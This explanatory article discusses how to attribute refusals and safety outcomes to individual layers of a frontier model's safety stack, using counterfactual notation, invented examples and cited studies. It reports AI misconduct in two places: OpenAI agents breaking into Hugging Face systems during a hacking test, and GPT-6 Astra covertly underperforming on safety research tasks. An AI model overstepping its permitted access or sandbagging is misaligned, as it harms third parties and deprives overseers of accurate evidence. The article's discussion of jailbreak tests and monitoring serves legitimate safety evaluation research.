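# Confounding from Stacked Safety Interventions in Frontier Language Models

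## The safety layers of a language model and what it means to credit one

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns in its training text. The most capable ones, called frontier models, could give help that their developers don't want them to, such as instructions for a weapon or working attack code. Developers use several measures at once to prevent this. They remove documents from the training text, train the model further on how to respond, place instructions before each conversation and run separate programs that check the model's output. Each measure is a safety layer, and all the layers that act on a deployed model form its stack.

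Developers usually apply the layers together, so when the finished product declines a harmful request, the refusal alone does not show which layer produced it or whether one layer would have been enough. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and it makes it hard to show that a particular measure made a model safe.

### One request, five layers

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to make a certain virus spread more easily between people. The first safety layer is pretraining data filtering. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model learns from trillions of words. Months before the user's question, the developer may have removed documents on this subject from that text. Filtering changes what the model learns, so a model that was never trained on the laboratory protocols cannot recite them even if it tries to answer, though it may still work out part of the answer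 from general biology.

Such ignorance can be hard to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats.

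"Filtered" can mean many things, however. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, says that the company filtered the model's training text for quality and safety. It describes keyword rules, matching against known files and model-based classifiers that screen out illegal content, and further filters that reduce personal information. It does not mention any dangerous scientific subjects, so a reader cannot tell whether the filtering had any bearing on the virus question.

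The next two layers change what the model tends to do. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example responses, some of which are refusals. In preference optimization, the developer trains it to produce responses that people or a grading model rate higher, using reinforcement learning or a direct method such as DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the assistant may decline the virus question but still have the relevant knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* relays the argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a suppressive "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has, which would explain why it can be fragile.

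The next layer is the system prompt, text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation. It changes the context in which the model reads the question but leaves the model's parameters the same. For example, a homework service might tell the assistant to decline anything about dangerous pathogens. The model follows such an instruction largely because earlier training taught it to rank the system prompt above what the user types. Developers test this directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model held to its higher-priority instructions in 99.99% of tests in which a user tried to override them.

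If the model answers anyway, an output classifier, which is a separate model that checks the response, can still block it. This changes what reaches the user but not how the main model behaves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models suited to the checking. Each labels content under a written policy, and OpenAI advises against using them as the assistant itself. Because they only label content, the product around them has to withhold the response.

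The user in this example may see much the same short apology whether the model refused or a classifier blocked its answer, but in the second case the model had already started to help.

### OpenAI's account of its own stack

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) groups the company's protections into four layers: model alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a closed computing environment), blocking safeguards, and monitoring. The layers follow the principle of defense in depth, meaning that if one fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert someone who can intervene.

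OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees and then the public gain access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that models undergo a safety review between stages, and that outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. Part of the background is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

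These four layers do not match the five in the virus example. "Model alignment" covers at least three of the five, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes alignment work that runs from pretraining interventions to more careful grading in reinforcement learning. An output classifier belongs with the blocking safeguards. Sandboxing mainly limits what an agent can reach when it runs code, so it matters little for a chat question. For deliberate misuse, *Path to Astra* gives a list closer to the example: refusals from post-training (the training that follows pretraining), system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. Offline detection may lead to the user losing their account, but it happens too late to change the first answer.

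At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. That is a reasonable question for a release decision, and the company can answer it without knowing how much each layer contributes, so a stack can pass even if one of its layers does nothing.

### Credit as a comparison

Crediting a safety layer means comparing how the full system behaves with how the same system behaves on the same requests without that layer. One of these two cases may never have occurred. For example, OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards it then had in production would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The incident is the case without those safeguards, and the tests stand in for the case with them.

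Let Y(f, s, p, q, c) be the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that end without harmful help reaching the user. Each argument represents one layer and equals 1 when the layer is on and 0 when it is off. For honesty, Y would be the share of questions that get an honest answer. Five layers give 2⁵ = 32 configurations. The product on sale has all five layers on, so its outcome is Y(1, 1, 1, 1, 1). "Off" also needs a definition, because a model with no fine-tuning at all is barely an assistant.

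| Symbol | Layer | A workable meaning of "off" |
|---|---|---|
| f | Pretraining data filtering | The same pretraining run with the removed documents left in |
| s | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, without the safety examples |
| p | Preference optimization | The same optimization, with no preference for safer responses |
| q | System prompt | A prompt without safety instructions |
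| c | Output classifier | Responses go to the user unchecked |

The added-alone effect of a layer is the change when a developer adds it to a model that has none of the others under study. For the classifier it is

Y(0, 0, 0, 0, 1) − Y(0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The removal effect is the change when a developer takes the layer out of the full stack. It is usual to write it so that a helpful layer gets a positive number:

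Y(1, 1, 1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 1, 1, 1, 0).

A layer's added-alone effect and its removal effect are equal when the layers' effects simply add up, but safety layers often overlap. People often speak as if the two effects were the same quantity anyway. Consider an invented example with 100 harmful requests, where only preference optimization and the classifier vary and the other three layers stay fixed. With neither, all 100 requests get harmful help. Preference optimization alone stops 80, the classifier alone stops 75, and both together stop 95. The classifier's added-alone effect is therefore 75 requests, and its removal effect is 95 − 80 = 15. For preference optimization, the added-alone effect is 80 and the removal effect is 95 − 75 = 20.

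If each layer stops the same requests whether or not the other is present, 60 of the 100 are requests that either layer would have stopped on its own. Those 60 are counted in both added-alone effects and in neither removal effect, so the added-alone effects sum to 155, far more than the 95 requests stopped, and the removal effects sum to only 35. It can be correct to credit the classifier with either 75 requests or 15, because the first figure is the effect of adding it alone and the second is the effect of removing it while the other layer stays in place.

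The gap between the two figures is an interaction: the effect of one layer depends on whether another is present. For preference optimization and the classifier, with the other layers on, the interaction is

[Y(1, 1, 1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 1, 1, 1, 0)] − [Y(1, 1, 0, 1, 1) − Y(1, 1, 0, 1, 0)].

The first bracket is the classifier's effect with preference optimization on, and the second is its effect with preference optimization off. In the invented case, with its three fixed layers on, the interaction is 15 − 75 = −60 requests, or −0.60 as a share. Redundant layers give a negative interaction like this. In a running product, the layer that acts first also hides what the later one would have done, which is called masking.

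Interactions can also be positive. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The extra refusals require both the training and the flag, because the flag would not change the answers of a model without that training, and the training does not move the boundary for unflagged users.

Two defences can work better together than either does alone even if their interaction is negative. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models became more robust to some attacks when the researchers added circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it turns towards harmful content. The paper compares this result with earlier work in which combined defences yielded "useful synergies". But in the invented example, the pair also beats either layer alone, 95 against 80 and 75, even though the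 interaction is strongly negative. Determining the sign of an interaction requires results from all four configurations, with neither layer, each layer alone, and both together.

### Why the effects are confounded

Someone testing a deployed assistant from outside sees only the configuration with every layer on. Suppose this configuration stops 95% of a set of harmful requests. The removal effect of the classifier is 0.95 − Y(1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and the second term could be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect lies between −0.05 and 0.95. Assuming that the classifier never makes matters worse narrows the range to 0 to 0.95, which is still too wide to be of much use. A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions determine its value, so this removal effect is not identified. Testing ten thousand more requests would give a more precise estimate of the 0.95 but leave the range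 about as wide as before.

Comparing one release with the next can show that a model refuses more harmful requests without showing which change was responsible. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the gain to new training techniques for robustness, and that may well be right. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists alignment improvements in the same release that range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The two percentages are good evidence that Astra refuses more of these requests than Sol, but they would be the same however the 32.5-point gain was divided among the changes.

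Tests with some layers off are useful if we keep track of which ones are off. The jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card attack the main model directly, without its production safeguards, and OpenAI describes them as measuring one layer of robustness. In the notation above, c is 0 but f, s and p are all on, so this "one layer" still combines three. The same card's evaluations for users under 18 used a different configuration, with the protections for that group in place. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would not give the contribution of those protections, because the requests also differ.

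Confounding is a shortcoming of the evidence, while interaction is a property of the system. Running the missing configurations removes confounding, most thoroughly in a crossed design that tests the layers in combination. A researcher who knew all 32 values of Y exactly would face no confounding but would still find the −0.60 in the invented case. Conversely, two layers whose effects simply add up, with no interaction, remain confounded for as long as the developer always switches them on together.

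### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know how much each layer contributes when they decide which to keep, and for a product already in use the relevant figure is the removal effect. Layers cost money and interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring the company's research models at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. It also warns that Astra's extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Layers also differ in how much work they take to change. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, while a new data filter requires a new pretraining run.

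Attribution also matters when something goes wrong. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted its November models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance regress. Such an adjustment can restore some of that resistance without identifying which training change weakened it.

Auditors need the answer because a developer may not realise how heavily its safety case depends on one layer. Their access determines which values of Y they can observe. Under agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, can receive model checkpoints (copies saved at particular points in training), training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR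 will assess alignment and monitoring separately. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. An auditor with only the public product could not easily answer those questions separately.

People who run a model's weights on their own machines lose the developer's system prompt and classifiers. The relevant figure for them is Y(1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and even that holds only until someone trains the model further. If the classifier accounts for most of the full stack's safety, tests of the product will make the bare model look much safer than it is. A copy trained on the model's outputs can have even less protection. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* concerns outsiders who make such copies of frontier models without permission. The copy can pick up dangerous skills and then help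 with attacks that the original would have refused to assist or that the original's safeguards would have blocked.

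## Why a refusal does not show which layer caused it

A tester of a deployed product sees the outcome of only one of the stack's 32 configurations, and so has one equation and 32 unknowns when working out what each layer contributes. Assuming that each layer misses a fixed share of harmful requests, independently of the others, reduces the unknowns to five miss rates, whose product is the share that gets past the whole stack. If the stack stops 99% of harmful requests, that product is 0.01, but many different sets of five miss rates would give the same result.

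### Two worlds with the same score

Two layers are enough to show the problem. Treat everything that shapes the main model's answer (data filtering, both kinds of fine-tuning and the system prompt) as one layer called "the model", and the output classifier as the other. Assume that with neither in place, every harmful request would get help. In world A, the model alone refuses 98% of the requests and the classifier alone stops 50%. In world B, the figures are swapped, so the model refuses 50% and the classifier stops 98%. If the two fail independently, the stack in either world stops

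1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

For 1,000 harmful requests, the two worlds break down as follows.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer would stop the request | 490 | 490 |
| Only the model would stop it | 490 | 10 |
| Only the classifier would stop it | 10 | 490 |
| Neither would stop it | 10 | 10 |
| Total stopped by the stack | 990 | 990 |

Removing the classifier leaves 98% in world A and 50% in world B, so its removal effect is 1 percentage point in A and 49 in B. If the classifier failed for an hour, the developer would have a small problem in world A and a serious one in world B. Someone who sees only whether the system gives harmful help can't tell which world they are in.

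A model and a classifier that each stop 90% also stop 99% together, as does any pair whose miss rates multiply to 0.01.

### When the layers fail together

Independence was a convenience, and there is often little reason to expect it. A request in an unusual language or an obscure technical vocabulary may get past the model and the classifier for the same reason. For two layers that see the same input and have miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

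p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With ρ = 0 this is the simple product.

In world A the formula comes to 0.01 + 0.07ρ. Because the two miss rates are so unequal, ρ can only range from about −0.14 to 0.14, which puts the stack's total between 98% and 100%. At 98%, the classifier misses every request that the model misses, so it adds nothing. At 100%, it catches all of those requests. Correlation can lower the total more when the layers are equally good. Two layers that each miss 10% stop 99% together if they fail independently, but only 90% if they miss the same requests. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

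Real layers can fall anywhere between these extremes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on the actions that AI agents propose, without an attacker who adapts to the checks. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1% of those actions, but both missed 5.2% (29 of 560), which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Fixed text-matching rules paired with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the rate expected under independence. Multiplying the layers' miss rates can therefore be about right when two layers work in very different ways, but a developer has to measure the pair to know.

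The correlation between the layers' misses is another unknown in attribution. A total of 99% also fits a third scenario, in which the model stops 95%, the classifier stops 90%, and their misses have a slight positive correlation of 0.08. Removing the classifier would then lower the total by 4 points. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results doesn't solve this problem. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, this method overestimated the assembled stack's performance wherever the data were precise enough to compare.

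### Masking and over-determination

The table above shows what each layer would do if it processed every request. In a running product, the model's refusals mask the classifier's effect, because when the model refuses, the classifier receives only an apology and has nothing to block. In world A, a log of 1,000 harmful requests would show 980 refusals and 10 blocks. A manager reading that log might conclude that the classifier is nearly useless, although on its own it would have stopped 500 of those requests.

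Suppose the developer moves the same classifier in front of the model, where it reads requests instead of responses and would stop the same 500. The log now shows 500 blocks and 490 refusals. The layers are as effective as before, the total is still 990, and removing the classifier would still let through only 10 more requests. The counts have changed because the log records each stopped request under the first layer that stops it.

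When the classifier acts last, each response it correctly blocks would otherwise have reached the user, so the number of correct blocks in the logs is the classifier's removal effect, which is 10 requests in world A and 490 in world B. A developer with good logs can therefore distinguish the two worlds, even if an outside tester can't. The model's removal effect is harder to measure. When the model refuses, the log doesn't contain the harmful answer it might have written, so no one can run the classifier on that answer.

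Training layers can mask each other too. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model to refuse nearly everything in a test set, preference optimization has few failures left to correct and will seem to do little. Refusal training also hides the effect of data filtering, because a refusal to answer the virus question from the previous section does not show whether the model ever learned the laboratory protocols.

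Improving a masked layer may not change what the whole stack blocks. Yang added extra rules that cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%. When combined with three AI judges, the extra rules stopped no additional actions, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

The 490 requests in the top row of the table are a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, because either the model's refusal or the classifier would have been enough to prevent the harm. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. If either layer were removed, the other would still have stopped the response, so by that test neither caused the outcome, although removing both would have let the harm through. How to split the credit is a matter of convention, and more data would not settle it.

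Redundancy also makes scores near the top of the scale hard to interpret. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same kind of task with a benign, borderline or dual-use target. The dual-use targets included toxins and tightly regulated pathogens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 each refused 100% of the dual-use prompts, but they refused 32.9%, 33.3% and 76.6% of the benign ones, respectively. Something about the system changed a great deal between 4.6 and 4.7, but the dual-use score could not rise because it was already at its ceiling. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out a similar problem with statistics about how layers combine: when layers almost never fail, the correlation between their failures is undefined rather than small.

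### Comparing one release with the next

Weidener and colleagues ran identical prompts through Opus 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. Going by the majority of the five answers, the newer version refused 23 prompts that the older one had answered, with no change in the other direction. This is good evidence that the system became stricter, but it does not show whether Anthropic changed the training data, the fine-tuning or a filter around the model, because the researchers reached all of these through the same programming interface.

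After adjustment for task and risk level, the study found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the rest, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6 to 78. It describes this as an effect of the company's whole access path. The study also offers two clues that a filter may be responsible. Its judges gave the same reason code, safety policy, to 99.8% of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, and changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. However, a model fine-tuned to refuse firmly and in standard words would probably produce much the same results.

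Developers sometimes disclose that they changed several layers at once. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 as more capable at cyber tasks than Fable 5, and reports that it updated the model's safeguards to stop fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. If Fable 5.1 answered more borderline security questions than Fable 5, the new model, the updated safeguards, or both could be the cause.

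Open-weight models have no hidden classifiers when researchers run them on their own machines, but their releases are still hard to compare. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with the roughly 2.2 points they estimated chance alone would produce. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, although both models had 7 billion parameters.

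The researchers do not try to explain such changes. They warn that the generations are not controlled variants, because the pretraining data mixture, the instruction tuning, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) and sometimes the scale all change together. A longer series of releases would not solve this, since each new release adds one more set of scores and several more changes. Comparing two versions can show a layer's effect when they differ only in that layer, but developers seldom release such a pair.

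### Layers with a common source

Different safety layers may be based on the same document. Suppose a developer writes a policy on questions about pathogens. Staff follow it when they write example refusals for supervised fine-tuning, a grading model applies it when scoring answers during preference optimization, and the output classifier uses it to label responses. If the policy fails to mention some route to a dangerous virus, all three layers are likely to have the same gap. Their misses are then positively correlated, even though the three pieces of software have nothing in common.

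A shared policy also makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. If the developer tightens one paragraph of the policy and then updates all three layers, refusals may rise sharply. The rise could fairly be attributed to the revised paragraph, but it is little evidence of which layer caused the additional refusals. Switching the classifier off afterwards would not recreate a system without the policy, because the model has learned it too.

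Dung and Mai argue that several standard training methods have this kind of overlap. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they could fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with an AI grader, and training a strong model on a weaker one's supervision shared almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that all three use pretraining followed by fine-tuning and depend on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The analysis was exploratory and theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect correlated failures but does not measure any.

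The other common source is the web. Since late 2022, people have posted large numbers of conversations with chat assistants, including the assistants' refusals. A developer who collects web text for pretraining will collect some of these refusals, so the model may learn to refuse before safety training begins.

### Refusals before safety training

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal in chat models is already present in their base versions, which have only been through pretraining. The pattern appeared much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, even though they wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests. They suggested that fine-tuning puts this existing pattern to a new use, whereas researchers used to treat refusal as a product of fine-tuning.

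A few months later, Kissane, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured refusals directly in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B), framed as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and counted answers that opened with common refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. So more than half of the refusals that might be credited to fine-tuning could have had an earlier source, at least in these three fairly small models.

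LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, even though its pretraining data predate ChatGPT, so leaked assistant conversations can't be the whole explanation. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were claims not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. People often write "Sorry, I can't help with that" online, and a program that continues text may produce it simply because it is a likely reply.

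Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* also questioned whether these were base models in the old sense. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe output, and the developers of Qwen2, a later model in the Qwen line, had mixed instruction examples and model-written text into its pretraining data. One participant in the discussion then tried Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text, and found that it refused 13% of the harmful requests. With a system prompt that only described a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, often as incompetently as LLaMA 1. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends partly on the prompt.

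Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have since looked for the parts responsible for refusals. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for "refusal circuits" in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They kept each model's parameters fixed and learned an on-off switch for each candidate neuron, a small unit inside the model. The search favoured small sets of neurons that would refuse harmful requests on their own while the rest of the model complied with them. In each model, it selected less than 1% of the candidates.

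The intact models refused 48.04%, 35.15% and 15.63% of harmful requests from a dataset that was not used to find the circuits. The circuits alone refused 100%, and the models without their circuits refused none. The 100% is hard to interpret because a circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would get the same score, so removal is the more informative test. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the researchers compared removing the circuit with removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

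| Share of HarmBench requests that got harmful help | Intact model | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.43% | 91.19% | 49.06% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.70% | 88.68% | 64.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.14% | 88.05% | 35.22% |

The Llama result is the cleanest, since removing random neurons made almost no difference. In Qwen, random removal accounted for more than half of the increase, so much of the damage was not specific to the circuit. The paper's appendix labels the Mistral model used in this test as instruction-tuned, so only Llama and Qwen clearly count as pretrained-only. The search also selected neurons whose removal would produce compliance, which gave them an advantage over the randomly chosen ones. The experiment is good evidence that parts of a base model can control refusal, but weaker evidence that pretraining built those parts for that purpose.

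When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, the circuits they found shared only 26% of their neurons on average, though each could produce refusals alone. Over-determination thus seems to occur within a single model as well as between a model and its classifier. The team also tracked Llama's circuit through early safety fine-tuning, starting each search from the previous result. The circuit changed gradually and was about 60% similar to the original after several steps. This fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on structure formed in pretraining, in which case a refusal by the finished model may depend on both stages.

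Developers can also change this starting point on purpose, for example by pretraining on text with regular reflections about safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that, before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two models trained with such reflections. If two developers applied identical fine-tuning to the first and last of these models, they might get different refusal rates and draw different conclusions about how well the fine-tuning worked.

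### What developers can see

A developer might reply that only outsiders face this problem, because its own engineers know what they changed and when, and they watch the test results as they go. On this view, if refusals rise from 60% to 85% on the day a new batch of safety examples goes into training, the engineers can tell that the new examples caused the rise.

Outsiders often lack basic facts about how a model was trained. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce mistaken refusals, tested several companies' finished models and found that one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The companies had not disclosed their training data or methods, so the study could not separate the causes of the models' behavior, and its main analysis used base models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. A developer has this information, and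 can also compare checkpoints from before and after a training stage or temporarily switch off a classifier.

Testing a stack as it is built measures only some of the effects its designers might want to know. If a developer adds the five layers in the usual order, from data filtering to the output classifier, and tests the system at every step, the tests cover six of the 32 possible configurations: none, the first layer alone, the first two, and so on up to all five. Those six give the added-alone effect of filtering and the removal effect of the classifier. The effects measured for the three layers in between hold only for each layer's place in the sequence. In the first section's invented example, preference optimization is credited with 80 requests if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. Even six configurations is a generous assumption, because the one with no layers requires a second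 pretraining run on unfiltered text.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much a whole training stage contributed to a model without retraining it. The developer has the final model but not the one that would have resulted without that stage, so the method estimates the missing model from records of the training run. It approximates the combined effect of individual training steps by adding up their separate effects, so it could be wrong where stages interact strongly.

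Tracing a behaviour back to its cause can also give false confidence. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model during reinforcement learning, so that the true cause was known, and tested whether attribution methods could find the training examples responsible. Much of their apparent success came from confounds. Ranking the training steps by update size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three training runs, it matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. An engineer who attributes a rise in refusals to a big training change just before it may similarly be judging by the size of the change.

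The engineers can tell what a change did in the existing stack if they changed only one thing and ran the same tests before and after. For a training change, they should also repeat the training run, since results can vary by chance. This is usually enough to decide whether to keep the change. They can't infer how the same layer would perform without the classifier, or how much of the final refusal rate comes from pretraining. If they changed the data, the grader and the classifier in the same month, they know what they changed but can measure only the combined effect, not how much each change contributed.

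## Measuring refusal and honesty so that layers can be compared

In the first section's notation, a harmful request counts as a success if no harmful help reaches the user. Many tests use a simpler measure, the share of requests the model refuses. The choice of measure can change which layers get credit, because data filtering and some kinds of training prevent harm without producing a refusal.

### Five ways a harmful request can end

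| Result | What happens | Layers most likely to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The main model declines, with or without an explanation | Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, system prompt |
| Block | A classifier or other component stops or replaces the response | Output classifier |
| Safe partial answer | The model gives general information and leaves out the dangerous detail | Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, system prompt |
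| Failed attempt | The model tries to help but doesn't know enough | Pretraining data filtering |
| Harmful answer | The user receives usable harmful help | None: each layer is there to prevent this |

A block hides the model's response, which might have been a harmful answer, a safe partial one or a muddled attempt. For each request, a tester with enough access should therefore record both what the model wrote and what the user received.

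In the hypothetical example below, a developer sends the same 100 harmful requests to a lightly trained model and to three versions of it, each with one layer added.

| | Starting model | With data filtering | With training to give safe partial answers | With an output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Safe partial answer | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
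| Failed attempt | 5 | 35 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmful answer | 45 | 15 | 17 | 10 |

If the developer counts model refusals, filtering and the classifier seem to do nothing, and the training seems to make the model worse. An outside tester who counts every apology, whether from the model or the classifier, would credit the classifier with 35 refused requests and filtering with none. The three layers have similar effects on harmful answers. Filtering reduces them by 30, the training by 28 and the classifier by 35.

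### Safe-completion training

OpenAI moved its models towards safe partial answers in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with the older approach, which trained a model either to comply fully or to refuse. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, and it answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the blunter one.

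Safe-completion training changes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, grading models give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of s = 0 and receives no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal may have s = 1 but a helpfulness score of only h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. An equally safe general explanation with h = 0.6 would receive 0.6, so training on this reward discourages bare refusals.

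To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions shared an architecture, pretraining text and general post-training recipe, and differed only in whether their safety training taught refusals or safe completions. The researchers tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. On dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers. On benign and malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, except that the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity.

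The two versions differed most in helpfulness, which the researchers rated from 1 to 4 and only for safe answers. A bare refusal scored 1. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion version averaged more than a point higher because it often offered cautions, alternatives or permissible information where the other version only declined. Someone counting only bare refusals would probably have concluded that the new training made the model less safe.

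OpenAI had also rewritten its policy to allow general answers on some subjects that its models used to refuse, and the automatic graders judged safety by the policy, which could favour the new method. However, human reviewers who never saw the policy reached a similar result on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

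The paper also compares two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method. Even the controlled pair doesn't show how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contributed, because the researchers changed both.

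On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as severe (moderately or highly harmful), compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages leave out the safe answers. If a model gives 10 unsafe answers, 4 of them severe, and a new layer turns 10 of its refusals into mildly unsafe answers, the severe share falls from 40% to 20% even though the model still gives 4 severe answers. Counting severe answers per 1,000 requests would avoid this problem. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts, so it did give fewer severe answers than o3.

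*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of post-training research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, so refusal counts are likely to become less informative.

### Failure without ignorance

A failed attempt may seem to be caused by data filtering even when the model has the knowledge. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when OpenAI presented the tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented them as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%. In most of the work sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. Marcus Williams, also quoted in the article, suggests that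 the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly.

These were legitimate research tasks, but a model could respond to a request about pathogens in the same way. A tester who assumed the model answered poorly because it lacked the knowledge would mistake an effect of later training for an effect of data filtering.

Brief fine-tuning can help to show whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a study in which researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers on command, in up to 90% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on just ten verified answers then recovered 83% to 99% of its performance in mathematics, science and programming. Ten examples could not have taught the model those subjects, so it must already have had the ability. A failure to recover performance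 is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because reinforcement learning alone almost never recovered the performance that this model was hiding.

### Four components of honesty

Honesty tests have a similar problem, because "honest" can mean several things that different layers affect.

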